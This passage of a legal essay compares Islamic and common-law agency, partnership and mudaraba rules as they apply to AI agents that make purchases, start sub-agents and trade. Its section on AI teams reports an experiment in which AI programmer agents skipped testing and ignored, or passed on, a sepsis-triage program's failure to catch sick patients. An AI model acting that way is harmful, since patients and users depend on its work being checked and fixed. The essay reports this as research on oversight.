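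Saudi Arabia's civil code differs from the Majalla here. Under article 489, as translated by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, an authorised sub-agent is the original principal's agent, but dismissing the first agent also dismisses the sub-agent.

### AI agents that start other AI agents

Suppose the shop owner tells an AI agent to restock the shop as it thinks fit, and it starts three more, for rice, oil and sugar. If the law treats AI agents as agents at all, article 1466 makes each of the three the owner's own agent. If he shuts down the original agent because it is behaving oddly, the other three keep their authority, and a later order for oil still binds him if it is within the mandate. To end their authority, he has to dismiss each of them, including any he doesn't know about.

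The rule makes sense for people. If the nephew dies on the road, his uncle still wants the friend to bring the rice. But users usually stop an AI agent because something has gone wrong, and the same fault may well have affected the instructions that agent gave to other agents.

A judge could avoid this result through article 3 of the Majalla, under which intention prevails over wording in contracts. A user who presses "stop" almost certainly means to stop everything, so the judge could treat pressing it as a dismissal of all four. Under the Twelver and Shafi'i rules, the user could instead allow the AI agent to appoint helpers only as its own agents, and their authority would then end with its own. This choice isn't available under the Majalla. Software can stop all the AI agents together, whether or not they still have legal authority.

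A program that only collects prices is not a sub-agent, because it makes no contract. It is more like a boy whom the nephew sends to read the signs on the stalls. Al-Marghinani's exceptions suggest that the first AI agent, even without permission to delegate, could let another one place the order if the first fixed the price or approved the deal.

An AI agent that starts a copy of itself is arguably still delegating, even if the copy has the same judgment, because the copy has different instructions and receives different information. In recent experiments, described below, a team of identical models could make very different choices from a single one.

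Delegation also affects who pays for mistakes. Under Saudi article 489, an agent permitted to appoint a sub-agent of his own choice is liable to the principal only for a fault in choosing the sub-agent or for harm from the instructions he gave the sub-agent. If the provider is the shop owner's agent, it would be liable for passing the order to another company's AI agent that it knew was unreliable, but probably not for an unexpected failure by a well-tested one. A contractor who hires a subcontractor, by contrast, remains liable to the client (article 473). The shop owner is therefore better off if the court treats the provider as a contractor.

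### Joint agents

A principal may also appoint two agents for one job. Under article 1465, if he appoints them at the same time, "one of them alone may not act as agent", in Hooper's translation, except to conduct a lawsuit, return something left for safekeeping or pay a debt. Any version that omits the "not" must be a misprint, since the exceptions would make no sense without it. If he appoints each of them directly and separately, either may act alone.

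Al-Marghinani explained the exceptions by asking whether the act needs judgment. Paying a debt does not, and two advocates speaking at once would disturb the court. A sale does need judgment, and the principal wanted both agents' judgment. This holds even if he has fixed the price, because the two might still get a better one or choose a more reliable buyer.

A shop owner could use this rule to make one AI agent check another. If he appoints both jointly to buy rice, an order that only one approved is outside the mandate. Once both have agreed, either may pay the 380 dinars. The check is weaker if both run on the same model, because the same trick may work on both.

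Agents appointed separately can each act alone, so the principal may end up buying twice. If on Monday he tells one AI agent to buy 100 kilograms of rice and on Tuesday, having forgotten, tells another to do the same, he may receive 200 kilograms. He could argue that the second agent's authority ended when the first bought the rice. Under AAOIFI's standard, an agency expires when the principal performs the task himself, and buying through another agent arguably counts as performing it himself.

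The other codes mostly match the Majalla on when joint agents must act together. Article 488 of the Saudi code also makes joint agents liable for the whole loss if they caused it by a common fault or if their task is indivisible, but not for what another agent did beyond his mandate. In *Islamic Laws*, the death of one joint agent ends the other's authority. By analogy, a purchase that needs two AI agents could not go ahead if the provider had withdrawn one of them.

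### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

Requiring several agents to take part does not ensure that any of them looks after the principal's interests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the job among eight programmers, who could not message one another. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

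One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so no program could meet both goals, and the AI agents had to choose between them. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models.

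Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Members of a team were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to somebody else. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

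The evidence is less clear for a second job, in which a news recommender had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this job, at 3 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiments also tested only one company's models.

The members of these teams did not all have to agree to one act, so they were not joint agents in the sense of article 1465. Each programmer was more like a sub-agent with a restricted mandate, and tended to stay within it, as classical law requires. The harm came from problems in nobody's mandate. In the rice example, one AI agent might notice that the seller's website is a week old but not report it, because its task is only to compare prices. Another might then pay, because its task is only to pay.

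Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety also did not close the gap. These results are evidence against relying on a rule like Saudi article 488 to make AI agents careful. Joint liability gives human agents a reason to watch each other because each may have to pay, but AI agents own nothing they could lose.

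The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team's. A shop owner could similarly give one AI agent authority over the whole purchase, including the power to stop a payment.

### Ending the agency

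A principal may normally dismiss his agent at any time (article 1521). AAOIFI explains on IslamicMarkets that agency is a delegation which nobody should have to continue. The agent may also resign, but he must tell the principal and remains responsible for the work until he does (article 1524). If the provider is the agent, it could not close its service during an order without telling the principal.

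The principal loses this freedom when another person's right depends on the agency. The Majalla's example is a debtor who pledges his property and appoints an agent to sell it if he fails to pay. He can't dismiss that agent without the creditor's consent. Suppose the shop owner pledges his freezer to a lender and gives an AI agent the power to sell it if he defaults. Read literally, the rule would stop him from switching the AI agent off, even if it was about to sell a 200-dinar freezer for 20. But the lender's interest is in getting the freezer sold, whichever agent sells it, so a court should let the shop owner stop the AI agent if he puts a reliable agent in its place.

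AAOIFI also treats agency as binding in some other cases, including when the agent works for a fee. A customer can still stop a paid AI agent, because the standard provides for a principal who ends the work early. He owes the full fee if he stops the agent without a good reason, but only the part it has earned if he has one. Saudi article 504 instead makes him compensate the agent for any harm caused by an untimely or unjustified dismissal.

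Death ends the agency unless another person's right depends on it, and the madness of either party also ends it (articles 1527 and 1530). In Hanafi law the principal's death ends the agency immediately, even if the agent has not heard of it. So if the shop owner dies on Sunday and his AI agent places its usual weekly order on Monday, the order is unauthorised. Under Saudi article 92, however, a contract still binds the principal if neither the agent nor the other party knew the agency had ended, so the seller could presumably claim from the estate.

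A jurist who accepts that software can have functional discernment might compare a badly malfunctioning AI agent to an agent who has lost his mind. In *Islamic Laws*, permanent insanity ends the agency, but intermittent insanity, as a precaution, does not. Most AI agents that fail do so only intermittently, so on this comparison the user would still have to dismiss them to end the agency.

### Whether the agent must know of his dismissal

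The schools disagree about an agent who makes a contract after his principal has dismissed him but before he hears of it:

| School | When dismissal takes effect |
| --- | --- |
| Hanafi | When the agent learns of it |
| Twelver | When the news reaches the agent |
| Shafi'i | Immediately; in another view, when the news reaches the agent |
| Hanbali | Immediately in the main view; when the agent learns of it in another |
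| Maliki | Disputed |

Jurists who held that dismissal takes effect immediately argued that it does not require the agent's consent, and so does not require him to know of it either. They compared it to divorce, which a husband could pronounce in his wife's absence. Al-Marghinani replied that this would harm the agent, who might pay a seller with the principal's money and then have to replace it himself. Ibn Qudama reported another argument against immediate effect, that an agent might sell food after his dismissal and the buyer might eat it before learning that the sale was void.

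Al-Marghinani's argument is weak when applied to an AI agent, which has no money of its own to lose. The argument about outsiders applies equally to software and people.

Under article 1525 of the Majalla, a creditor who appoints an agent in the debtor's presence to collect a debt cannot dismiss the agent without the debtor's knowledge. If the debtor pays the agent without knowing of the dismissal, he owes nothing more. A shop owner who has told a customer to pay through his AI agent should therefore tell that customer when the arrangement ends. At common law, apparent authority protects third parties more generally, until they have notice that the agency has ended.

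### An order placed one minute after revocation

Suppose the shop owner revokes his AI agent's access in the provider's app at 10:00, while the agent is comparing two offers. At 10:01 the agent orders 100 kilograms of rice for 380 dinars, and at 10:02 it reads the revocation. Such a delay is realistic, because in the software that Srinivasan and colleagues built for their experiments, messages wait in a queue until the AI agent has finished its current turn.

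On a literal reading of article 1523, the order binds the shop owner, because nobody had informed the AI agent by 10:01. Under al-Nawawi's preferred view, the agent's authority had already ended, so the order does not bind him.

However, it is unclear what it means to inform software. If an AI agent has no understanding, it never learns anything in the ordinary sense, so under a strict reading of the Hanafi rule it could never be dismissed. The sensible substitute is to end its authority when the revocation reaches the provider's system, which here is 10:00. Otherwise, software that was slower to read its messages would keep its authority for longer. The provider is also the only party that could have made the AI agent check for a revocation before ordering.

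The seller knew nothing about the revocation, but Saudi article 92 protects him only if the AI agent was also unaware of it. He would therefore lose that protection if the provider's receipt of the message counted as the AI agent's knowledge. He might still rely on the Saudi electronic transactions law, which could attribute the order to the shop owner without relying on agency. If the AI agent is merely a tool, he has a simpler argument, since the shop owner's own equipment sent him an order and nobody withdrew it before he accepted. But a seller who hears of the mistake within minutes has usually spent nothing and can cancel the order at little cost.

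The shop owner's position is worse if the order came from a second AI agent that the first had started. Under the Majalla, dismissing the first agent does not dismiss the second, so even an order at 10:30 would bind him unless his revocation covered both agents and had reached the second. Saudi law dismisses the second agent automatically at 10:00. But article 92 still binds him if neither the second agent nor the seller knew of the dismissal, so the Saudi rule may help him no more than the Majalla does against an innocent seller.

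## Partnership: shared authority, profit and loss

An agent ordinarily works for somebody else's profit. If he takes a share of that profit, he becomes a partner, and many jurists then give him more discretion and treat him differently when the business loses money. Some AI providers charge a share of what their customers gain, so partnership law may fit them better than agency law.

### Partners as agents and guarantors

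Suppose the shop owner and the baker next door put 6,000 and 4,000 dinars into a joint business selling flour. Under article 1333 of the Majalla, every partnership by contract includes agency, so each partner buys and sells for both. This is a limited partnership ('inan), which does not require equal shares. If the baker buys flour from a miller on credit, the miller can claim the price only from him, because the rights of the contract belong to the partner who made it (article 1377). But if the baker borrows money for the business, both partners owe it (article 1380).

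In an unlimited partnership (mufawada), each partner is also the other's guarantor. The miller who sold the baker flour could claim payment from the shop owner, and so could the tailor who made clothes for the baker's family (articles 1356 and 1357). The partners must keep their capital and profit equal, and if one inherits cash, the partnership becomes a limited one. The Majalla's drafters noted that unlimited partnerships are rare. Shafi'i jurists hold them invalid, according to Islamonweb's *Partnership Contracts in Islamic Finance*.

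The guarantee becomes dangerous if one partner uses an AI agent. Suppose the baker's software orders 8,000 dinars' worth of flour on credit, ten times what the business needs. In a limited partnership the miller has to claim payment from the baker, but in an unlimited one he can claim it from the shop owner, who may never have seen the software. Article 1377 gives the shop owner some protection by letting a partner dismiss an agent whom the other has appointed to buy, sell or hire. By analogy, either partner could switch off the other's AI agent.

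Partners may divide profit as they agree, but they bear losses in proportion to their capital. If both work, the shop owner and the baker may split the profit equally despite their unequal contributions. If they lose 1,000 dinars, though, the shop owner bears 600 and the baker 400, even if they agreed otherwise (article 1369). AAOIFI's partnership standard, which appears in IslamicMarkets' *Sharikah Musharakah and Modern Corporations*, has the same rule. The partners may change the profit ratio at any time, but not the division of losses.

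A person can earn profit through property, work or liability (article 1347), and someone who contributes none of these gets nothing. Two tailors who take orders jointly share the wages even if one falls ill, because both were liable for finishing the clothes (article 1392). Partners without capital who buy on credit earn their profit by being liable for the price (article 1400).

### Mudaraba

AAOIFI's *СС 13* begins its definition of mudaraba with the words "a partnership in profit". The parties share only profit, because the investor supplies all the capital and the manager, who supplies the work, has no share in the losses.

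The contract is older than Islam. In *الأصل في الوكالة الخصوص، وفي المضاربة العموم*, Jamil al-Khalaf (2015) quotes the jurist Ibn Hazm on its origin among Quraysh, the Prophet's tribe, who lived by trade. People too old, young, ill or busy to travel gave money to someone who would trade with it for a share of the profit. The Prophet left the practice in place.

Al-Khalaf also cites a story about two sons of the caliph Umar. The governor of Basra lent them public money that he had to send to Medina, so that they could buy goods in Iraq and sell them at home. They made a profit, and Umar demanded all of it because the governor had not offered the same loan to the rest of the army. One son objected that they would have had to repay the money if it had been lost. Someone present suggested treating the loan as a mudaraba, and Umar took the capital and half the profit.

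The story is good evidence that the Prophet's companions knew the mudaraba contract, but weaker evidence of its rules. A mudaraba manager would not have had to replace money lost through no fault of his own. The son's argument that he would have had to replace it therefore supported treating the money as a loan, which would have let him keep all the profit. Umar seems to have accepted a compromise.

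The manager holds the capital in trust, becomes the investor's agent when he trades with it, and becomes joint owner of any profit (article 1413). If he breaks the investor's terms, the law treats him as if he had wrongfully taken the capital (article 1421).

Suppose an investor gives a manager 100,000 dinars, and they agree that 60% of any profit will go to the investor and 40% to the manager. The first venture makes 20,000 dinars. The investor receives 12,000 and the manager 8,000, and they close the accounts. They then start a second venture on the same terms with 100,000 dinars, and it loses 15,000. The investor bears the whole loss and gets back 85,000, and the manager receives nothing for his work.

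The result depends on closing the accounts between the ventures, because losses come out of profit before they reduce the capital (article 1427). If the two ventures had been one partnership, the overall profit would have been 5,000 dinars, with 3,000 for the investor and 2,000 for the manager. Even if the first profit had already been paid out, the manager would have had to return 6,000 of his 8,000 dinars. In the Hidaya, al-Marghinani held that if the partners divide a profit and continue the partnership, and capital is later lost, they must return what they took until the capital is restored.

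An investor can restrict the manager. Hakim ibn Hizam, the companion who traded in sheep for the Prophet, used to hand over capital on condition that the manager did not take it through a valley, buy animals with it or carry it by sea. A manager who ignored these conditions was liable for the money. Al-Khalaf reports that most jurists do not let the investor restrict the manager too tightly, for example to goods that are seldom on sale, but Hanbali jurists allow this.

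Under article 1421, a manager who breaks the terms bears any loss from the forbidden business but also keeps any profit. If he spends 10,000 dinars on animals against the terms, he keeps a profit of 3,000 but has to replace a loss of 3,000. This follows the principle that profit goes with liability, but it lets a manager gamble for himself with the investor's money, and the investor is protected only if the manager can pay.

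### Three levels of authority

Hanafi jurists grade the manager's acts by how clearly the investor must have permitted them. Hooper's translation of the Majalla and al-Khalaf's account give much the same scheme:

| What the investor has said | What the manager may do |
| --- | --- |
| Only that he should trade | Buy goods for resale, sell for cash or on customary credit, appoint agents, hire, store, give and take pledges, and travel |
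| "Act as you think fit" | Also mix the capital with his own property, bring in another partner or pass the capital to another manager |
| Express permission for the particular act | Make gifts, lend the capital, or take on debts beyond it |

Custom can widen the first level. If merchants in the town usually mix their own money with the capital they manage, the manager may do so without asking (article 1415). No permission covers unlawful goods, such as wine or pork.

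The second level covers acts that merchants do for profit but that expose the investor to other people's affairs. Lending and gifts are at the third level because they are not trade, so even a broad permission to trade does not cover them. Debts beyond the capital are also at the third level, because they put more at risk than the investor handed over.

If the investor permits such debts, the goods the manager buys with them belong to both, as in a partnership on credit (article 1418). If they own the goods equally and lose 4,000 dinars on them, the manager owes 2,000, although he would have owed nothing for the same loss on the investor's capital.

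Under this scheme, an AI agent trading with a user's 5,000 dinars could place orders and pay for storage. It would need the second kind of permission to pool the money with other customers' funds, and the third to trade with borrowed money. Users could easily give the second kind by accident, because people often tell an AI agent to use its judgment when they only mean that it should stop asking questions. Under Hanafi law, a merchant who told his manager to use his judgment allowed him to hand the capital to a stranger.

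### The maxim on default scope

Hanafi jurists have a maxim that agency is specific by default and mudaraba is general. An agent may do only what his principal's words or custom allow, while a mudaraba manager may do whatever merchants ordinarily do unless the investor has ruled it out.

The maxim matters most when the parties disagree and neither has proof. If a principal says he authorised only cash sales and his agent says he authorised credit too, judges believe the principal. In the same dispute over a mudaraba, they believe the manager if he swears an oath. The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi explained that the manager is claiming only the authority that an unqualified contract already gives him, so the investor has to prove the restriction.

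Al-Khalaf collects the reasons for the two defaults. An agent has only the authority his principal gave him, and he cannot carry out an order he does not know. The purpose of a mudaraba is profit, which a manager can hardly make if he has to ask before each deal. The manager is also a partner in that profit.

Only the first half of the maxim has general support. Hanafi and Hanbali jurists accept the second half, but Maliki and apparently Shafi'i jurists treat the manager much like any other agent. Al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i, required the manager to act for the investor's benefit. Al-Shirazi, also a Shafi'i, did not let him sell on credit or below the market price.

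The specific default plainly applies to a task such as an order for 100 kilograms of rice. An instruction to "make these 5,000 dinars grow by trading in spices" sets a goal instead, and resembles a mudaraba. A jurist could argue that the general default should apply to it, because software given a goal needs the same freedom as a manager given capital.

The argument covers only part of the classical reasoning. A manager had wide discretion partly because he shared the profit and earned nothing if he traded badly, which gave the investor some reason to rely on his judgment. An AI agent has no such stake. Many goals also have nothing to do with trading profit. A shop owner who says "Keep the shop stocked" gives a broad instruction but offers no share of his earnings, so the instruction still creates an agency, and custom fills in the details.

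An AI agent's mandate is therefore better read as specific, even when the user states only a goal. A general mandate becomes a plausible default when the provider takes a share of trading profit, because the provider is then a partner with a stake. A provider relying on that default would also have to accept a manager's other duties.

### Whether an AI system could be a partner or manager

An AI system cannot join most partnerships because it owns no capital and cannot take on liability. In a partnership for work, each partner earns his wages by being liable for the job, and in a partnership on credit, he earns his profit by owing the price of the goods. An unlimited partnership would require the system to guarantee the other partner's debts.

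Mudaraba looks more promising, since the manager contributes only work. But article 1408 requires the manager to have an agent's capacity. Sartawi denies that software has this capacity, as do Saparwadi and colleagues. Even a jurist who accepted functional discernment would have to say who receives the manager's 40%, since software has no dhimma and so cannot own the share.

Al-Khalaf reports that jurists agree that an outsider who does no work cannot be given a share of the profit, unless he is the slave of one of the parties. A slave's share in effect belonged to his master. Under Seyyed Hoseini and Pooryoosofizade's "smart slave" theory, a share assigned to an AI system would likewise go to whoever counts as its master. If that is the provider, the provider is the real partner. If it is the user, he simply keeps that share of his own profit.

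In the classical arrangement called ibda', the investor keeps all the profit and bears any loss, and the person who trades is an unpaid agent (article 1351). Ibda' describes an AI agent that trades for its user much better than mudaraba does, although classical law still required the trader to have discernment.

An AI system also loses nothing when its work fails. A manager who trades for a year without profit loses a year he could have spent earning wages, which makes it fair for the investor to bear the whole financial loss. An AI system has no wages to give up, and the provider pays for its electricity and computing, or the user does through a subscription.

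### The provider as manager

A provider is normally a company, so it has the legal capacity to contract. Suppose an investor lets a provider's AI agent trade with 100,000 dinars, and the provider takes 40% of the profit. The Majalla requires the investor to deliver the capital to the manager, here the provider. AAOIFI's standard, as given in IslamicMarkets' *Mudarabah*, also accepts free access to the capital, so a connected trading account would probably be enough.

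Whether the provider does the manager's work is less certain. Under article 1344, if one man lends an animal to carry another man's goods and they agree to share the profit from selling the goods, the partnership is defective. The owner of the goods keeps the profit, and the owner of the animal receives only a fair hire. The same applies to a man who lends his shop. If an AI agent is only a tool that the investor uses, its provider resembles the owner of the animal and should charge rent.

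The Majalla also describes how the owner of equipment can become a real partner. If one man owns a mule and another a camel, and they jointly undertake to transport goods, they may share the earnings equally even though the camel carries more. If they only agree to hire out the animals and pool the money, each keeps the fee for his own animal (article 1397). In the first case, both men are liable for delivering the goods.

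A provider has a good claim to a share of the profit if it undertakes to trade for the investor and accepts responsibility for doing so properly. It loses the best argument for its 40% if its terms describe the product as software only and disclaim all responsibility for how it trades. Hanbali law might be more favorable to such a provider. Ibn Qudama allowed a man to give his animal to someone who would work with it for a share of the earnings, and the provider could compare its software to that animal.

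A charge based on savings is an agent's fee, governed by agency law. Suppose the AI agent buys rice on the shop owner's behalf for 380 dinars, 20 below his limit, and the provider takes 30% of the difference, or 6 dinars. The 20 dinars are not trading profit, because the shop owner has sold nothing. The provider owes no refund if the shop owner later sells the rice at a loss.

### Terms that break the rules on loss

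As a trustee, the manager may not guarantee the capital. Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-3.7 Mudarabah* (2008) puts any loss on the investor, up to the amount of his capital, but makes the manager pay for losses that come from misconduct, negligence or breach of contract. Several terms that a provider might want, or advertise, conflict with these rules or with those of the Majalla and AAOIFI:

| Term | Result |
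| --- | --- |
| The provider repays half of any trading loss | The term has no effect, and the investor bears the whole loss (article 1428) |
| The provider takes 500 dinars of profit each month | The partnership is defective, because profit shares must be fractions (article 1412) |
| The provider takes 40% of each gain and ignores losing trades | The charge is too high, because losses come out of profit first (article 1427) |
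| The provider takes 2% of the capital a year and 20% of the profit | AAOIFI does not allow a share based on capital, or in principle a fee on top of a profit share |
| The investor bears losses from the provider's negligence | The Bahraini rule puts these losses on the manager |

AAOIFI permits a separate service contract between the two parties if it is independent of the mudaraba. A provider could charge for a service such as bookkeeping, but a subscription for the trading itself would look like a second payment for the manager's work.

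The effect of losses on a manager's share is easy to overlook. In *Can a Trading Platform That Takes Profits for Signal-Based Trading*, an investor who had put $1,500 into a trading platform asked the Shafi'i jurist Carr about an arrangement in which each participant put 1% of his capital into every trade, and the platform and its expert took 40% of any gain. If this investor makes ten trades of $15, gaining $5 on five and losing $5 on the other five, he breaks even before the platform takes its share. If the platform ignores the losing trades, it takes $10, whereas a mudaraba manager would get nothing because there is no net profit. If the participants make the trades themselves, the platform may not be a manager, and an agreed fee for its research would be safer.

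Even lawful terms can encourage a provider to take risks. Munawwar and Irkhami (2026) observe in *Reinterpretasi Teori Agency dalam Perspektif Fiqh Ekonomi Islam* that managers may take excessive risks because they do not bear the full harm. Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain or lose 20,000 dinars. On a 40% share, the provider receives 8,000 or nothing, an average gain of 4,000. The investor gains 12,000 or loses 20,000, an average loss of 4,000. A human manager has the same temptation, but a loss can wipe out his income for the year. A provider with a thousand customers can expect some of them to profit every month, and an extra trade costs it almost nothing.

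Munawwar and Irkhami want audits and Sharia supervisory boards, and also rely on the manager's sense of trust as an inner restraint. That restraint might work on the provider's employees, who decide how much risk the software may take, but it cannot work on software without a conscience. The investor also depends on the manager's figures. If the two disagree about whether there was any profit, the manager's word stands under article 9 unless the investor proves otherwise.

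The effect of an invalid term depends on what it covers. An invalid promise to share losses is removed, and the partnership remains valid. A term granting a fixed sum from the profit makes the whole partnership defective, and the investor then takes all the profit and pays the manager a fair wage (article 1426). The wage cannot exceed what the manager would have received under the contract, and he gets none if there was no profit. If the contract gave a provider acting as manager 3,000 dinars of a 20,000-dinar profit, the provider would receive 3,000 for work worth 5,000 and 1,500 for work worth 1,500.

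## Common-law agency compared

English judges developed common law case by case, and courts in the United States, Canada, Singapore and many other countries inherited it. Most scholars who write in English about AI agents and agency have it in mind. Common law protects sellers better than Hanafi law does when a principal has privately limited the agent's authority, and this protection matters a great deal if the agent has no money of its own.

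### Agency in the Restatement

The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises American case law in the Restatement. Courts often follow it, although it does not bind them. The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which obliges the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. The principal must show that he wants the agent to act on his behalf and subject to his control, and the agent must agree.

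A nephew who agrees to buy rice for his uncle is an agent, but a wholesaler who buys rice hoping to sell it to the uncle is not, because he acts for himself.

*Apparent Authority* (Open Casebook, 2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believes. A nephew acting for his uncle has actual authority to do what he reasonably thinks his uncle wants, judging by what his uncle has told him, including steps his uncle never mentioned. In another example from Open Casebook, a person asked to repair a car's brakes does not need separate permission to turn the wrench, but he could not reasonably take the request as permission to open a laboratory to develop new brakes.

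Apparent authority can exist without actual authority. Suppose the uncle tells a rice seller, "My nephew does my buying", and privately tells the nephew not to pay more than 400 dinars. If the nephew pays 420, the purchase binds the uncle, because the uncle led the seller to reasonably believe that the nephew had authority. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, states that apparent authority can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts.

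A person who never told the seller anything may still be liable by estoppel if the seller acted on a mistaken belief to his detriment, and the person either carelessly caused that belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

Ratification works much like ijaza. The uncle can approve an unauthorised purchase afterwards, in words or by conduct such as reselling the rice. The purchase then binds him as if he had authorised it from the start. He must know the important facts, accept the whole bargain or none of it, and decide before the seller withdraws.

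If the nephew buys in his own name and does not mention his uncle, the uncle is an undisclosed principal. Both men are then parties to the contract, so the seller can claim the price from the nephew or, once he learns about the uncle, from the uncle. If the nephew says from the start that he is buying for his uncle, he normally owes the seller nothing.

The agent does, however, make the seller one promise of his own, that he has authority to act for the principal. According to Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, anyone who claims to contract for another person implicitly gives this warranty. If he has no authority and the principal is not bound, he must compensate the seller, including for the profit the seller expected from the deal.

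The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to use his position to profit from third parties or to deal with his principal on behalf of the other side. The principal can consent to either, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses everything that would reasonably affect the principal's decision.

Finally, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. An employee here means an agent, paid or unpaid, whose principal may control how he does the job. If the uncle has this control over the nephew's errands and the nephew carelessly breaks a stranger's jars while fetching the rice, both may be liable. The uncle is not liable if the nephew had gone off on business of his own.

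### Why the Restatement treats a program as an instrument

Under the Restatement, software cannot be an agent. Its commentary, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021), requires a principal or agent to be a person, able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties, which excludes animals and inanimate objects. Kleinberger (2011) states the same rule in a textbook on agency and partnership, and applies it even to a program that serves as an intermediary.

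This requirement resembles the dhimma. The common law also has a counterpart to discernment. A child acting as an agent can bind the principal to a contract that would not bind the child, but Seng and Tan point out that the child must understand enough to consent to the agency and do the task. Software therefore faces both obstacles that it faces in Islamic law. But American courts have less reason to examine its understanding, because its lack of legal personality already excludes it from being an agent.

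The Restatement treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In one of its illustrations, a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a neighborhood shop and pays the shop later. He owes for the beer even if the dog goes on its own, because he has acted through the dog.

The example works because the man and the shop already have an arrangement, and the dog does not bargain. An AI agent that chooses among five suppliers and negotiates the price does much more than the dog, so the example is weak support for treating the two the same way.

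The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, supports the instrument theory more directly. It allows programs to form contracts, and its official comments hold the user responsible for the results because a program is a tool with no will of its own. But its drafters foresaw in 1999 that programs might someday act autonomously, and wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

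### The debate over agency status

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for treating AI systems as legal agents, in a 2009 article and in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. As Seng and Tan report, they argued that an AI system can have authority to make contracts for its operator without being a legal person. They compared the system to a child acting as an agent, and argued that it exercises discretion because it may make choices its principal would not have made. Agency law is designed for such discretion, since it limits what an agent may decide.

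They also thought the instrument theory had led American courts to inconsistent results. In one case, a court found that a coin-operated locker could not consent to look after a customer's goods, and in another, a court found that a bank's night deposit box could not consent to receive a customer's money. But a defender of the theory can reply that the owners of the locker and the box consented when they installed them. These cases seem to show courts applying the theory badly.

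Seng and Tan answer that AI systems have no real autonomy, because humans set the performance measures that determine what the systems do. They describe the systems of 2021 as "Weak AI", unable to handle an arbitrarily wide range of new tasks, and leave the question open for stronger systems. This part of their argument is weaker now, since AI agents pursue open-ended goals for days at a time.

Seng and Tan's objection about authority has held up better. A human agent who exceeds his authority breaks his implied promise to the seller, but a program cannot make that promise or pay for breaking it. If the user has to pay because he owns the software, he becomes both principal and agent. If the developer has to pay, developers in effect become agents, which Seng and Tan consider remarkable, though it would be less so for a provider that sells shopping as a service.

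Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think that such a provider may be the customer's agent, although its software cannot be. A court would consider, among other things, how the customer set up the software and what terms he accepted. If the provider were his agent, it would owe him fiduciary duties. Some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship, and Stern and Greenwood suggest that others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding. The provider's choice of words should probably not decide whether it is an agent, but it is evidence of what the parties agreed.

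Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to identify problems. In his example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The user does not say which methods are acceptable, when the agent should consult him, or whether it may delegate work. Principals usually manage human agents through incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work on software that makes hard-to-interpret decisions and acts at very high speed and scale. He therefore wants new technical and legal systems to make AI agents visible and to assign liability for them.

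In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about existing technology. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than apply it directly to software. Many of the controls already exist in APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to each other. A shop's system can refuse a request whatever the AI agent's reasons, which is more dependable than threatening the AI agent with a lawsuit. But they find that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train AI agents to respect those duties.

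Most of these scholars agree that software itself cannot bear an agent's liabilities. They disagree more about whether agency law should still determine what the software's user and provider owe.

### Recent cases and Anthropic's prospectus

Courts have so far decided cases about automated systems without accepting the systems as agents. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and made the airline compensate the passenger for misleading him. The decision carries limited weight because it came from a small-claims tribunal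 and concerned a chatbot that gave information but did not make purchases.

In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. As in Stern and Greenwood's analysis, the alleged agent was the company rather than its software. The ruling was preliminary and concerned discrimination law, but it shows that supplying software does not automatically prevent a company from being an agent.

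The closest case to a mistaken purchase is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore. After a fault on Quoine's trading platform, B2C2's software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal upheld the contracts, with one judge dissenting on the question of mistake. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, because the software itself had no knowledge. That test suits a program whose user wrote its fixed rules, but it is much less useful for the shop owner's AI agent, because the agent's engineers never considered his rice purchase.

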